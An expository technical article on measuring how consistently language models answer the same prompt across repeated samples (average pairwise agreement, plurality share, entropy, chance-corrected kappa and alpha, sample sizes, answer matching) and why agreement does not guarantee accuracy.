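# Pairwise consistency of model reasoning across samples, and its relation to accuracy

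## What repeated sampling reveals about a model

Repeated sampling means sending the same prompt to a language model many times and comparing the answers, which may differ. Researchers summarise the comparison as a rate of agreement, and both they and the engineers who build on these models often treat a high rate as a sign that the answer is right. Much of the appeal is that nobody needs to know the correct answer to measure agreement, but this also means that the rate can be high when the model is wrong.

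Suppose a model receives the following word problem ten times. Henry rides his bicycle 60 miles and makes two stops, one after 20 miles and one 15 miles before the end. How far did he ride between the stops? Six of the ten answers are 25, three are 40 and one is 45. The counts are invented, but the problem comes from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, where Google's model PaLM-540B did produce the answer 40, by subtracting the first 20 miles from 60 and leaving out the last 15. (45 is the distance from the start to the second stop.)

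A reader who does the sum knows that 25 is right. A reader who cannot do it has only the counts 6, 3 and 1, and can still infer a fair amount. An eleventh attempt would probably give 25 too, with a chance somewhere near six in ten, though ten attempts pin that chance down poorly: a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.31 to 0.83. And because the problem has a single right answer, at least four of the ten attempts must be wrong, whichever answer is the right one. So disagreement proves that some of the answers are wrong, but the six matching answers do not prove that 25 is right. Nor is 0.6 the probability that 25 is right. If the model left out the last 15 miles more often, the same counts could come out with 40 in front. Here is what the 6/3/1 split allows:

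| Which answer is correct | Share of samples that are correct | Most frequent answer |
|---|---|---|
| The one that came up six times | 0.6 | right |
| The one that came up three times | 0.3 | wrong |
| The one that came up once | 0.1 | wrong |
| None of the three | 0 | wrong |

### From tokens to an answer distribution

The variation comes from how a model produces text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs it picks one. A setting called temperature controls this choice. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, which researchers call greedy decoding. Higher temperatures make it more likely to pick less probable ones.

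On problems like Henry's, models usually write out their working before they answer. That working is a *reasoning chain*, and one chain together with its final answer makes one *sample*. The probability that a model writes a particular text *s* in response to a prompt *x* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, set out:

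$$P(s \mid x) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Here $s_i$ is the *i*-th token and $s_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before it. The product shrinks fast. A chain of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003, so two long samples will rarely match word for word. Their final answers match far more often, because many different chains lead to the same answer. One of the chains that Wang and colleagues print for Henry's problem subtracts both 20 and 15 from 60. Another places the second stop at mile 45 and then subtracts 20. Both end at 25. The probability of an answer *a* is the sum over every chain *r* that ends in it:

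$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r, a \mid x)$$

These probabilities, one for each possible final answer, make up the *answer distribution*. It is specific to one question and one set of conditions, so changing the temperature, model version or wording may change it. Researchers can't add up all the chains a model might write, so they estimate the distribution by drawing samples and counting the answers, as the ten attempts at Henry's problem do.

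The *modal answer* is the one the model gives most often, and the *plurality share* (m) is the fraction of samples that give it, 0.6 in the example. *Average pairwise agreement* (A) is the fraction of all pairs of samples that match, here 18 of 45, or 0.4. The plurality share is a score for one answer, while A describes the question as a whole. Liu and colleagues similarly distinguish confidence, which attaches to a particular output, from uncertainty, which does not depend on any one output.

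*Per-question accuracy* (p) is the probability that a single sample is correct. A low p doesn't necessarily mean the modal answer is wrong. When p is 0.3, the right answer is still the modal answer if the errors are spread over seven wrong answers at 10% each, but not if they are concentrated on one.

### Repeatability and correctness

Measurement specialists have long distinguished consistency from accuracy. *Reliability & Validity Defined*, a teaching page from the University of Texas Medical Branch, gives the example of an alarm clock set for 7:00 that rings at 6:30 every morning. The clock is reliable in the sense that it does the same thing on every trial, but it is wrong each time.

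NIST (1994), the US standards institute, defines repeatability as the closeness of successive measurements of the same quantity under the same conditions, and accuracy as the closeness of a measurement to the value of that quantity. Error has two parts. Random error is the gap between one measurement and the mean of infinitely many repeated ones, and systematic error is the gap between that mean and the true value. Averaging repeated measurements reduces random error but not systematic error, so however many mornings the alarm clock goes off, its owner can't tell whether it is right without a second clock.

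Names, dates and multiple-choice letters have no mean, so the definitions cannot be applied to language models unchanged. The natural substitute for the mean is the modal answer over infinitely many samples. If the modal answer is right, a wrong sample is random error that voting over more samples can correct, but if it is wrong, more samples make the vote more likely to return the wrong answer.

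Measures of consistency can be designed to show clearly that it is separate from accuracy. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) run an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) several times on each task, record the success rate $\hat{p}$, and score the consistency of outcomes on that task as $(2\hat{p} - 1)^2$. An agent scores 1 if it succeeds every time or fails every time, and 0 if it succeeds on half its runs. The researchers treat consistency as independent of raw capability because a weak system can be perfectly consistent.

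Language models fairly often give the same wrong answer across samples. *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports an example in which the small open model Llama3-8B-Instruct was asked to count the full stops in a short string of punctuation, using step-by-step reasoning. Five samples gave the answers 5, 3, 3, 3 and 3. The string has more than three full stops, so the modal answer was wrong despite a plurality share of 0.8.

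*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports two further cases from DeepSeek-V3. Asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to respond only if it knew, the model gave three different dates, all wrong. Asked ten times for the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK", it answered either 2 or 3 each time, when the word has one D. Accuracy was zero on both questions, but agreement was zero only on the birthday. Ten samples that share only two answers must match in at least 20 of their 45 pairs, so A was at least 0.44 on the letter count, higher than the 0.40 in the Henry example, where six of the ten samples were right.

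All of these cases concern repeated samples of one unchanged prompt, the equivalent of NIST's "same conditions", and from here on "agreement" means agreement among such samples. Rewording a question and checking whether the answer stays the same tests robustness to the input, which Rabanser and colleagues distinguish from consistency. Comparing the answers of different models is a third kind of test. Its weakness is that models share errors more often than they would if they failed independently, as Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) found on financial exam questions in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*.

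### From voting to confidence

Agreement between reasoning chains first drew wide attention as a way to get better answers. In 2022, Wang and colleagues sampled 40 chains per question and returned the most frequent final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. Researchers had generally used greedy decoding for reasoning problems, because a problem with one fixed answer seemed to call for the model's single best attempt. Taking the most frequent answer instead raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. The much smaller UL2-20B improved from 4.1% to 7.3%.

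Weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to the chain, adjusted for length, resulted in 74.1% accuracy. The weights hardly mattered because the model gave its good and bad chains about the same probability, so only the vote counts distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

The method relies on the hypothesis that faulty chains of reasoning are less likely than correct ones to reach the same answer, since a hard problem usually has several routes to its one right answer. Wang and colleagues called the method "self-consistency", but several later papers use that word for the plurality share, so the term can mean either a procedure or a score. *Majority voting* is a plainer name for the procedure, although the winning answer needs only the most votes, not more than half.

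In the same paper, Wang and colleagues also found that the share of chains agreeing with the winning answer rose and fell with accuracy on GSM8K, and suggested that low agreement could serve as an "uncertainty estimate". Others soon used agreement to estimate confidence. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) needed answer probabilities from commercial models that did not provide them, so they drew ten samples per question and used the frequency of each answer. In *Methods to Estimate Large Language Model Confidence* (2023), GPT-4 diagnosed each medical case eleven times at a high temperature, and the confidence score was the share of runs that gave the most common diagnosis.

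Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tested the idea on a larger scale in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. They asked several models the same short factual questions 100 times each and compared how often each model gave its most common answer with how often that answer was right. This checks *calibration*, the match between a confidence score and the observed frequency of correct answers. Among answers with a score of 0.7, about 70% should be correct. Accuracy rose with frequency in every model they tested, and for o1-preview the two were roughly equal.

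Agreement across samples is now routinely used to measure confidence. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) draws up to 20 samples per medical question at temperature 0.7 and converts the spread of the votes into a confidence score. It separately reports the fraction of correct samples, an estimate of p. Other systems respond to low agreement by drawing more samples, passing the question to a larger model or declining to answer. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, objects that this treats several distinct claims as one, because a score may be good at ranking right answers above wrong ones even when every replacement answer it triggers is also wrong.

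### Two readings of high agreement

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, gives two explanations for why a model repeats an answer across samples. The model may be "genuinely certain", meaning that it learned the fact or a reliable method in training. Or it may be repeating one mistake because every sample relies on the same memorised shortcut, misconception or preference for options in a certain position.

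There is evidence that agreement across samples tracks accuracy, and also that it can be mere repetition of a mistake. The upward curves of Wei and colleagues would be hard to explain if agreement were only repetition, but they show averages over many questions, and any one question may differ greatly from the average. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) looks at individual errors on trivia questions and checks each against three further samples. All three matched the wrong answer in four of nine errors by a DeepSeek model and in two of eight by Anthropic's Sonnet, among them a false account of where the ambulance originated. The misconception often stayed the same even though the wording varied. These numbers are enough to show that unanimous errors happen, but too small to show how common they are.

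Wang and colleagues defend the optimistic reading with an analogy to a person who reaches the same answer by several ways of thinking and is therefore entitled to more confidence in it. The analogy is fair to the extent that the ways of thinking really differ. Ten samples are statistically independent draws, since no chain influences another, but they all come from the same trained parameters, so a misconception stored there can affect every one of them.

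Agreement between samples is weaker evidence of accuracy when a question has few possible answers. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question in nine samples out of ten. Its accuracy is 0.9 if "yes" is right and 0.1 if it is wrong, but the samples agree equally often in both cases because there is only one possible wrong answer. On Henry's problem, a faulty chain can end at almost any number, so the same wrong answer would come up six times in ten only if the chains had a common cause of error. Agreement on 25 is therefore better evidence that the answer is right, though not conclusive, since many chains could make the same mistake, such as leaving out the last 15 miles.

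## Calculating average pairwise agreement

On Henry's problem (25 six times, 40 three times, 45 once), A was 18/45, or 0.40. There is no need to list the pairs to find it. If answer *a* came up $n_a$ times in *n* samples, each of its copies matches $n_a - 1$ others, and the estimate for the question is

$$\hat{A} = \frac{\sum_a n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

For Henry's problem the top line is 6×5 + 3×2 + 1×0 = 36 and the bottom line is 10×9 = 90. (The formula counts every pair twice, once in each order, which doesn't affect the ratio.)

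The hat on the A marks it as an estimate. The true value is the probability that two fresh samples match. If the model gives answer *a* with probability $q_a$, two independent samples both give it with probability $q_a^2$, and so

$$A = \sum_a q_a^2$$

Any pair of samples matches with probability A, so $\hat{A}$, the average over all the pairs, has expected value A. The pairs are not independent, since each of the ten samples belongs to nine of them, but expected values add whether or not the quantities are independent. The estimator is therefore unbiased. Some sets of ten samples give too high a figure and some too low, but the expected error is zero. This holds even for two samples, when $\hat{A}$ can only be 0 or 1.

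Squaring the observed shares and adding them gives 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, which is too high on average because it also pairs each sample with itself, and a sample always matches itself. The excess is $(1-\hat{A})/n$, or 0.06 here. With the same $\hat{A}$, it would be 0.20 for three samples and 0.006 for a hundred, so a study that used this sum with few samples would overstate its model's consistency. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) uses the unbiased formula on incorrect samples alone to estimate how often two wrong answers coincide.

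Some researchers instead pick one sample as a reference and count how many of the others match it. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), a paper on repeated runs of AI agents, points out that the result depends on how the reference was chosen. On Henry's problem, a sample with the answer 25 matches five of the other nine (0.56), one with 40 matches two (0.22), and the one with 45 matches none. The average over all ten possible references is 0.40 again. A is equal to this average, so it doesn't depend on the choice of reference.

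### Plurality share, entropy and unanimity

Entropy, like A, summarises the whole answer distribution and not just the leading answer. Its formula is $-\sum_a q_a \log_2 q_a$, which is 0 when every sample gives the same answer and grows as the samples spread over more answers. Here are the measures for several ways in which ten samples can divide:

| Counts | Plurality share | A | Entropy (bits) | Unanimous? |
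|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 | yes |
| 9, 1 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.47 | no |
| 6, 4 | 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.97 | no |
| 5, 5 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 1.00 | no |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 1.30 | no |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 1.77 | no |

With a plurality share of 0.6, A can be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.47. The measures can also rank questions differently. A 5/5 split is more consistent than Henry's 6/3/1 by A and by entropy, but less consistent by plurality share. It is also worse for anyone taking a vote, because the vote is tied.

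Still, A and the plurality share can't differ by much. For the underlying probabilities, m² ≤ A ≤ m, so m lies between A and the square root of A. If A is 0.81, the most common answer has a probability between 0.81 and 0.90.

A has an advantage when there are few samples, because the observed plurality share tends to be too high. Suppose a model gives two answers with equal probability. The true m is 0.5, but in ten samples one answer usually gets ahead by luck, so the observed plurality share averages about 0.62. $\hat{A}$ averages exactly 0.5, which is the true value of A. Entropy calculated from observed shares also tends to overstate agreement.

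Unanimity is the strictest measure, and it is easy to misread because it depends on the number of samples. The probability that all N samples of a question agree is $\sum_a q_a^N$, which equals A when N = 2 and falls as N grows. If a model gives one answer 95% of the time and another 5% of the time, A is 0.905 for any number of samples, but the chance of unanimity is about 0.77 with five samples and 0.36 with twenty. *Replayable Financial Agents* gives a similar calculation for a 90/10 split (73% with three runs, about 43% with eight) and concludes that comparisons between systems should use the same number of runs or account for the difference.

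Unanimity does carry information that the benchmark average of A lacks. Imagine two models. The first has a 95/5 split on every question. The second always gives the same answer on 80% of questions and splits 50/50 on the other 20%. Their average A is almost the same, 0.905 and 0.900, but their unanimity rates are not:

| Samples per question | 95/5 on every question | Fixed on 80%, 50/50 on 20% |
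|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.80 |

The first model looks slightly more consistent with three samples and the second does with five, but with twenty the two look very different. The average of A does not show whether disagreement is spread thinly over all questions or concentrated in a few, so it is worth also publishing the distribution of A across questions.

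A researcher with ten samples can use all of them to compare results with a three-sample study. The share of all possible groups of three in which every sample agrees is an unbiased estimate of the probability that three samples will all agree. On Henry's problem, there are 120 such groups. Twenty contain only 25s and one contains only 40s, so the estimate is 21/120, or 0.175.

### Correcting for chance

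A model that picked among four options at random would still agree with itself a quarter of the time. Statisticians met this problem long ago with human raters, who sort items into a few categories and sometimes agree by luck. Their solution is to ask how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the raters achieved:

$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

In Fleiss' kappa, the version for more than two raters, $A_e$ is the agreement expected if each rating were a random draw from the overall mix of labels. It equals the sum of the squared label shares, with answers pooled across all questions. If a model uses four options equally often, $A_e$ is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and an average A of 0.40 gives a kappa of (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.20. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for agreement below chance.

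Krippendorff's alpha is related to kappa but more general. It equals $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. If all differences between labels count equally, $D_o$ is $1 - A$, and alpha is almost the same as kappa on a large dataset. But alpha can also be calculated when some answers are missing, and it can treat a rating of 4 as closer to 5 than to 1.

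Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, use alpha to measure how consistently language models grade other models' text. To show why alpha is needed, they give an example in which one of two labels makes up 95% of all ratings. Chance agreement is then 90.5%, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance. In their tests, Qwen3-32B compared each pair of chatbot conversations three times. It gave the same verdict all three times for 61.3% of pairs, and alpha was 0.563, well below the conventional threshold of 0.8.

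When one category dominates, correcting for chance can make kappa low even though raw agreement is high. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models*, had two people and a language model check 96 research papers for several features. The arithmetic is the same for these three different raters as for repeated samples of one model. For a rare feature, whether the paper shares a data repository, all three agreed on 91.7% of papers, but kappa was only 0.40. For a more common feature, whether the paper cites available data, all three agreed on only 69.8% of papers, but kappa was higher, at 0.52.

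| | Shares a data repository | Cites available data |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of "yes" ratings | 4.9% | 30.2% |
| Average pairwise agreement | 0.944 | 0.799 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.908 | 0.578 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.40 | 0.52 |

Because nearly every rating for the repository question was "no", the agreement expected by chance is 0.908. The raters exceeded this by 0.037, out of a possible 0.092. The low kappa reflects real disagreement: one rater found a repository in eight papers and the other in three, and the published rates imply that they coincided on only two. The raw percentage mostly measures agreement about which papers lack a repository, which was very high, even though the raters agreed poorly about which papers have one.

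Repeated samples can also have higher raw agreement but lower alpha when most items fall into one category. In *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods*, Soares de Lima, Casanova and Furtado (2026) had three language models sort 1,126 arguments by type of reasoning, three times each at temperature 0.7. Alpha was 0.748 for mathematical proofs, which fell into several types, but only 0.582 for everyday arguments, 94% of which fell into a single type. Together with the published label shares, these alphas imply raw agreement of roughly 0.86 for proofs and 0.95 for everyday arguments. The researchers warn that alpha alone would make genres dominated by one type look less reliably measured than they are.

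So a single chance-corrected figure is hard to interpret without the raw agreement and the label shares. In the extreme case where a model answers C to every question, A and $A_e$ are both 1, and kappa is undefined because it is zero divided by zero.

Correcting for chance agreement is also unnecessary for many reasoning benchmarks. It makes sense when all questions share one small set of labels. On open-ended problems like Henry's, each question has its own possible answers, so random agreement is close to zero and the correction has little effect. A high kappa also doesn't by itself make an answer more likely to be right, since a model can score 1 by giving the same wrong answer every time it is sampled on a question, as long as the wrong answers differ between questions.

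### From one question to a benchmark

The usual benchmark figure is the plain average of $\hat{A}$ over questions, which weights each question equally. The alternative is to pool all the pairs and take the share that match. The two methods give the same result if every question has the same number of samples. Otherwise, pooling gives more weight to questions with more samples. Twenty samples make 190 pairs and five make only 10, so a question with twenty samples has 19 times the weight of one with five. If software draws extra samples for hard questions, pooling lowers the average. The gap is sometimes small. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), which compares the verdicts of different AI judges on the attributes of a text, agreement was 0.892 when averaged item by item and 0.907 when pooled.

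Pooling the answers themselves and calculating one $A$ from the totals would be a worse mistake. That gives the chance agreement $A_e$, which measures how strongly the model prefers certain labels overall, not how consistently it answers the same question.

The margin of error should be based on the number of questions, because pairs from the same question tend to match or differ together. For example, a benchmark might have 100 questions with ten samples each, an average A of 0.70, and a standard deviation of 0.30 between questions. Treating its 4,500 pairs as independent would give a 95% interval of about 0.70 ± 0.013. The correct interval, based on the 100 questions, is about 0.70 ± 0.06, more than four times as wide.

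A bootstrap over questions gives such an interval without assuming a particular distribution. The computer picks 100 questions at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and keeps all ten samples of each. It then calculates the average A, and repeats both steps several thousand times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of these averages. Althoubi resamples problems in this way 20,000 times.

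Resampling the individual samples instead would bring back the bias of the squared shares, because the computer would sometimes pick the same sample twice and the copies would match. On Henry's problem, the resampled values of $\hat{A}$ would centre on 0.46 rather than 0.40.

A bootstrap over questions shows how much the result might change with other questions of the same kind. Estimating how much it would change if the same questions were run again requires a different interval. Potamitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, ran language models up to 30 times on six sets of tasks and resampled whole runs to get such intervals. Their intervals are for benchmark scores, where resampling runs does not create false matches. The median interval width for models was about 5 percentage points with three runs, 3.2 with ten and 1.9 with thirty.

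### How many samples to draw

The right number depends on whether the aim is to describe a whole benchmark or to judge a single question. For a single question, a handful of samples is very little. Suppose the true probabilities for Henry's problem were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so that A is 0.46. The standard error of $\hat{A}$, which is the typical size of the miss, would be:

| Samples | Standard error of $\hat{A}$ |
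|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.04 |

With ten samples, an average pairwise agreement of 0.35 or 0.60 would not be unusual. Even ten identical answers do not rule out a model that answers differently about a quarter of the time. If a model's most likely answer had a probability of 0.74, ten samples would all match it about 5% of the time.

These errors largely cancel in a benchmark average, and for a fixed total number of samples, it is usually better to add questions than to take more samples per question. Suppose a researcher can draw 1,000 samples in total, the true A varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.30, and every question is as noisy as Henry's. The standard error would be 0.044 with 50 questions and twenty samples each, 0.033 with 100 questions and ten samples each, 0.026 with 200 questions and five samples each, and 0.024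 with 333 questions and three samples each. It would rise back to 0.026 with 500 questions and two samples each.

Haldar and Hockenmaier used three runs after finding that using up to ten did not significantly change alpha. This is expected because extra runs make the estimate more precise without systematically raising or lowering it, whereas they tend to lower the rate of unanimous agreement.

These calculations suggest using about three to five samples per question to compare models on a large benchmark, and twenty or more if the agreement on each question will be used to decide something, such as whether to trust the answer. If a benchmark has few questions, taking more samples of each can't make up for that.

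### Unparseable answers

Before counting, software has to extract a final answer from each sample and recognise that "25", "25.0" and "25 miles" are the same (free-text answers need a comparison of meaning). Sometimes there is nothing to extract, because the model ran out of tokens, refused, or chose an option that was not on offer. What happens to these samples can change A more than many of the differences that researchers want to measure. Say that ten samples contain six 25s, two 40s and two with no readable answer:

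| Treatment of the two unreadable samples | A |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 32/56 = 0.57 |
| Treat "no answer" as an answer of its own | 34/90 = 0.38 |
| Treat each as matching nothing | 32/90 = 0.36 |

Althoubi excludes unusable responses from the multiple-choice statistics. Before they were removed, one model appeared to give 20 distinct answers on a benchmark with four options; afterwards it gave four. Models differ in how often they produce unusable responses, so including these responses would distort comparisons between models.

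Leaving samples out can also bias A. Althoubi found that the unusable responses were systematically longer than the rest. If long responses are more common on hard questions, dropping them removes samples where the model's answers are likely to differ, which makes A too high. It therefore helps to report the answer rate, the share of samples with a usable answer, alongside A. In Althoubi's main comparisons, which test the same model with reasoning on and off, the two answer rates never differed by more than 2%.

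A model that declines to answer five times out of five is behaving consistently, so it seems reasonable to count a refusal as an answer. A chain that hits the token limit hasn't reached an answer and is better left out. A question with fewer than two usable samples has no A and must be dropped from the average, and the number of dropped questions should also be reported.

### Stable scores and changing answers

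A model's benchmark score can stay steady even when its answers change. The score counts only how many answers are right, so an answer that changes from wrong to right offsets one that changes from right to wrong.

A model's total score can stay nearly the same across repeated attempts even when many of its answers change. In the second half of 2023, Bertschmann, Xu and colleagues put 335 multiple-choice questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2, models now several generations old, five times each (*Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology practice exam*, 2026). GPT-4 got 272, 274, 274, 269 and 270 right. Its total was the same on the second and third attempts, but 35 answers changed. Between the fourth and fifth attempts, its total rose by one, while 12 answers went from wrong to right, 11 went from right to wrong, and nine switched from one wrong option to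 another.

Simple probability predicts this steadiness. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to 265 of the questions and is equally likely to be right or wrong on each of the other 70. Between any two attempts, about 35 of the 70 would switch between right and wrong, but the total score would typically change by only about six questions, or less than 2% of the exam.

Consecutive attempts by GPT-4 matched on about 90% of questions, but all five attempts matched on only 79%. Both figures describe the same data, and the second is lower because it requires five answers to match instead of two. The study doesn't report average pairwise agreement (A), but its counts of distinct answers per question show that A is between 0.87 and 0.91.

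Llama-2 gave the same answer all five times on 273 questions (81%), slightly more often than GPT-4, although it got only about half the exam's questions right. It answered 171 correctly on its second attempt, so it must have given the same wrong answer five times on at least 102 questions, nearly a third of the exam. The study used the models' public web pages over three months, and if the companies updated the models during that time, as they may have, some of the changes in answers are not due to sampling.

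Potamitis and colleagues studied 12 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and divided the variance in their item scores over repeated runs by source. Differences between whole runs, where a model did better or worse overall, made up only 0.6% of the variance. Another 26.7% remained unexplained after they accounted for the benchmark, the model, the item, how well each model did on each item, and the number of tokens used. This remainder includes cases where a model gets an item right on one run and wrong on the next. The pattern is consistent with the radiation exam, where totals also varied little while results on single items varied a good deal. But the researchers left the variation within individual problems to future work, so they have no count of changed answers.

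Small differences in the total can still matter when two models are close. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, o4-mini beat Claude Haiku 4.5 in 88% of paired runs. A single run of each would therefore have tied them or ranked them in the wrong order about one time in eight.

Measuring agreement requires a record of the answers themselves, because a model that switches from one wrong option to another is marked wrong both times. GPT-4 did this on nine questions between its last two attempts at the radiation exam, so only 90% of its answers matched even though 93% of its marks did.

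## Deciding whether two reasoning chains agree

Calculating A requires a rule for when two samples match. The rule is obvious for multiple-choice letters, but two reasoning chains almost never match word for word, so the evaluator must decide which differences to ignore. This choice can change A a great deal.

Here are three short chains for Henry's problem, in which he rides 60 miles and stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end:

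1. After the first stop, 40 miles remain. The last 15 come after the second stop, so the stops are 25 miles apart.
2. The second stop is at mile 45. The first is at mile 20, so the stops are 25 miles apart.
3. After the first stop, 40 miles remain. So the stops are 40 miles apart.

Chains 1 and 2 reach the same answer by different routes. Chains 1 and 3 start with the same step but reach different answers, because chain 3 leaves out the last 15 miles. Which pair agrees more closely depends on the rule used to compare them.

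### Matching final answers

Under the coarsest rule, two chains agree if their final answers match once put in a standard form, whatever the reasoning. *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a symbolic maths library to check whether the boxed final answers of two maths solutions are numerically equal. By this rule, chains 1 and 2 match and chain 3 matches neither, so one of the three pairs agrees and A is 0.33.

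If the software fails to recognise that two answers are equal, A comes out too low. The opposite error is to count two chains as agreeing when they share only the answer. This is a bigger problem for computer programs, which have no single final answer to compare. Liu and colleagues sort faulty programs by the type of error Python reports. They label any program that runs but produces wrong results "WrongAnswer", so two such programs count as making the same mistake even if their bugs are unrelated.

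Comparing standardised answers sorts the samples into separate groups. If the first sample matches the second and the second matches the third, the first must match the third. The pairwise formula based on answer counts relies on this property, which most finer rules for judging agreement don't guarantee.

### Matching meanings

Two free-text answers can mean the same thing even if they don't match in any standard form. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, give the example of a question asking which city had Zeus as its patron god. "Olympia" and "Zeus was the patron god of Olympia, Greece" are the same answer, and "Corinth" is a different one.

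A language-inference model, a small classifier that estimates the probability that one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither, can be used to judge whether two answers agree. Under the mutual entailment rule, two answers match if each entails the other. The rule requires both directions because a specific claim entails a vaguer one. For example, if the stops are 25 miles apart, they are more than 20 miles apart, but the reverse does not follow. Semantic entropy, a widely used uncertainty score, groups samples by mutual entailment and calculates the entropy of the groups. It misses a mistake that the model repeats in every sample, because those samples form a single group.

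The classifier's verdicts may be inconsistent. Suppose it matches sample 1 with sample 2 and sample 2 with sample 3, but not sample 1 with sample 3. A is 2/3 if the software counts matching pairs directly, 1 if it groups all three because each matches at least one other member, and 1/3 if it compares each new sample only with the first member of a group.

The result also depends on whether the rule requires entailment or only the absence of contradiction. Lin and colleagues show ten answers to the question of why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating, including "a large flock of birds" and "Soldiers returning from battle". These answers don't contradict each other, so a rule that checks only for contradictions gives fairly low uncertainty, even though most of the ten answers are poor. A rule that requires entailment correctly gives high uncertainty, and entailment also worked better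 overall in their tests.

Comparing meanings with embeddings takes less compute than using a language-inference model, because an embedding model processes each sample only once, while a language-inference model processes every pair. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity and is 1 when they point in the same direction.

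Embeddings are weak at detecting disagreement because texts on the same subject look alike to them even when their conclusions differ. Liu and colleagues had the model Qwen3-8B write 32 chains for each of 30 problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. Of the 403 pairs they picked in which the chains ended in different answers, 308 (76%) had a cosine above 0.95. On one geometry problem, 27 chains gave the correct answer of 504 and a few others gave answers such as 48 and 424, but the cosines between chains with these three answers were all at least 0.997. The researchers attribute this to embeddings mostly capturing vocabulary, style and topic, while a mathematical error may change only one step or one digit.

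This is good evidence against treating a cosine above 0.95 as a match. It is weaker evidence that embeddings contain no information about agreement, because the researchers don't report the cosines of pairs with the same answer, which may be even higher. The embedding model also accepts at most 512 tokens, so the cosines for long solutions may reflect little more than their openings.

### Graded agreement

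Entailment probabilities and cosines are matters of degree, and turning them into match or no match throws information away. The alternative is to average the similarities themselves. If $s(r_i, r_j)$ is the similarity of samples *i* and *j*, on a scale from 0 to 1, graded agreement among *n* samples is

$$\hat{A}_s = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} s(r_i, r_j)$$

When every similarity is either 0 or 1, the average similarity across pairs is the ordinary pairwise estimate. The graded version doesn't use groups, so it works even when the similarities don't divide the samples neatly. But it requires comparing every pair, which means 45 comparisons for ten samples and 4,950 for a hundred. An average of 0.8 could also be high on one similarity measure and typical of unrelated texts on another, so only averages from the same measure can be safely compared.

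The simplest such measure is the Jaccard index, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. It ignores word order and handles negation badly. "The stops are 25 miles apart" has a similarity of 0.86 to "The stops are not 25 miles apart" and 0.71 to "The stops are 40 miles apart".

Lin and colleagues derived a widely used uncertainty score from graded similarity. They treat the *n* responses to a question as points in a network. The link between two responses has a weight $w_{ij}$ from 0 to 1, for example the average of the entailment probabilities in the two directions. The degree of a response is the sum of its links, and the degree matrix *D* lists these degrees along its diagonal. With *I* for the identity matrix, the score is

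$$U = \frac{\operatorname{trace}(nI - D)}{n^2} = \frac{n^2 - \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}}{n^2} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}(1 - w_{ij})$$

The trace is the sum of the diagonal. *nI* contributes *n* for each of the *n* responses, and *D* subtracts all the links. If $1 - w_{ij}$ is the distance between two responses, the result is the average pairwise distance, as Lin and colleagues point out. The sum includes each response paired with itself, at a distance of 0, so the score is a little lower than the average over distinct pairs:

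$$U = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)(1 - \hat{A}_s)$$

For the ten samples of Henry's problem that split 6/3/1, with exact matching of answers, U is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, or 1 minus the sum of the squared shares. If every question has the same number of samples, the extra factor (0.9 here) doesn't change how the questions rank.

Dividing a response's degree in the same network by *n* gives a confidence score for that response. With exact matching, an answer of 25 scores 0.6, which is the plurality share. Bhattacharjya, Ganesan and colleagues (2025) note in *SIMBA UQ* that this is equivalent to averaging a sample's similarity to the others. They also replace the average with a function learned from a small set of questions with known answers. In their experience, word-overlap measures like Jaccard suit this scoring best, although they tested it partly on database queries, where wording matters more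 than in ordinary prose.

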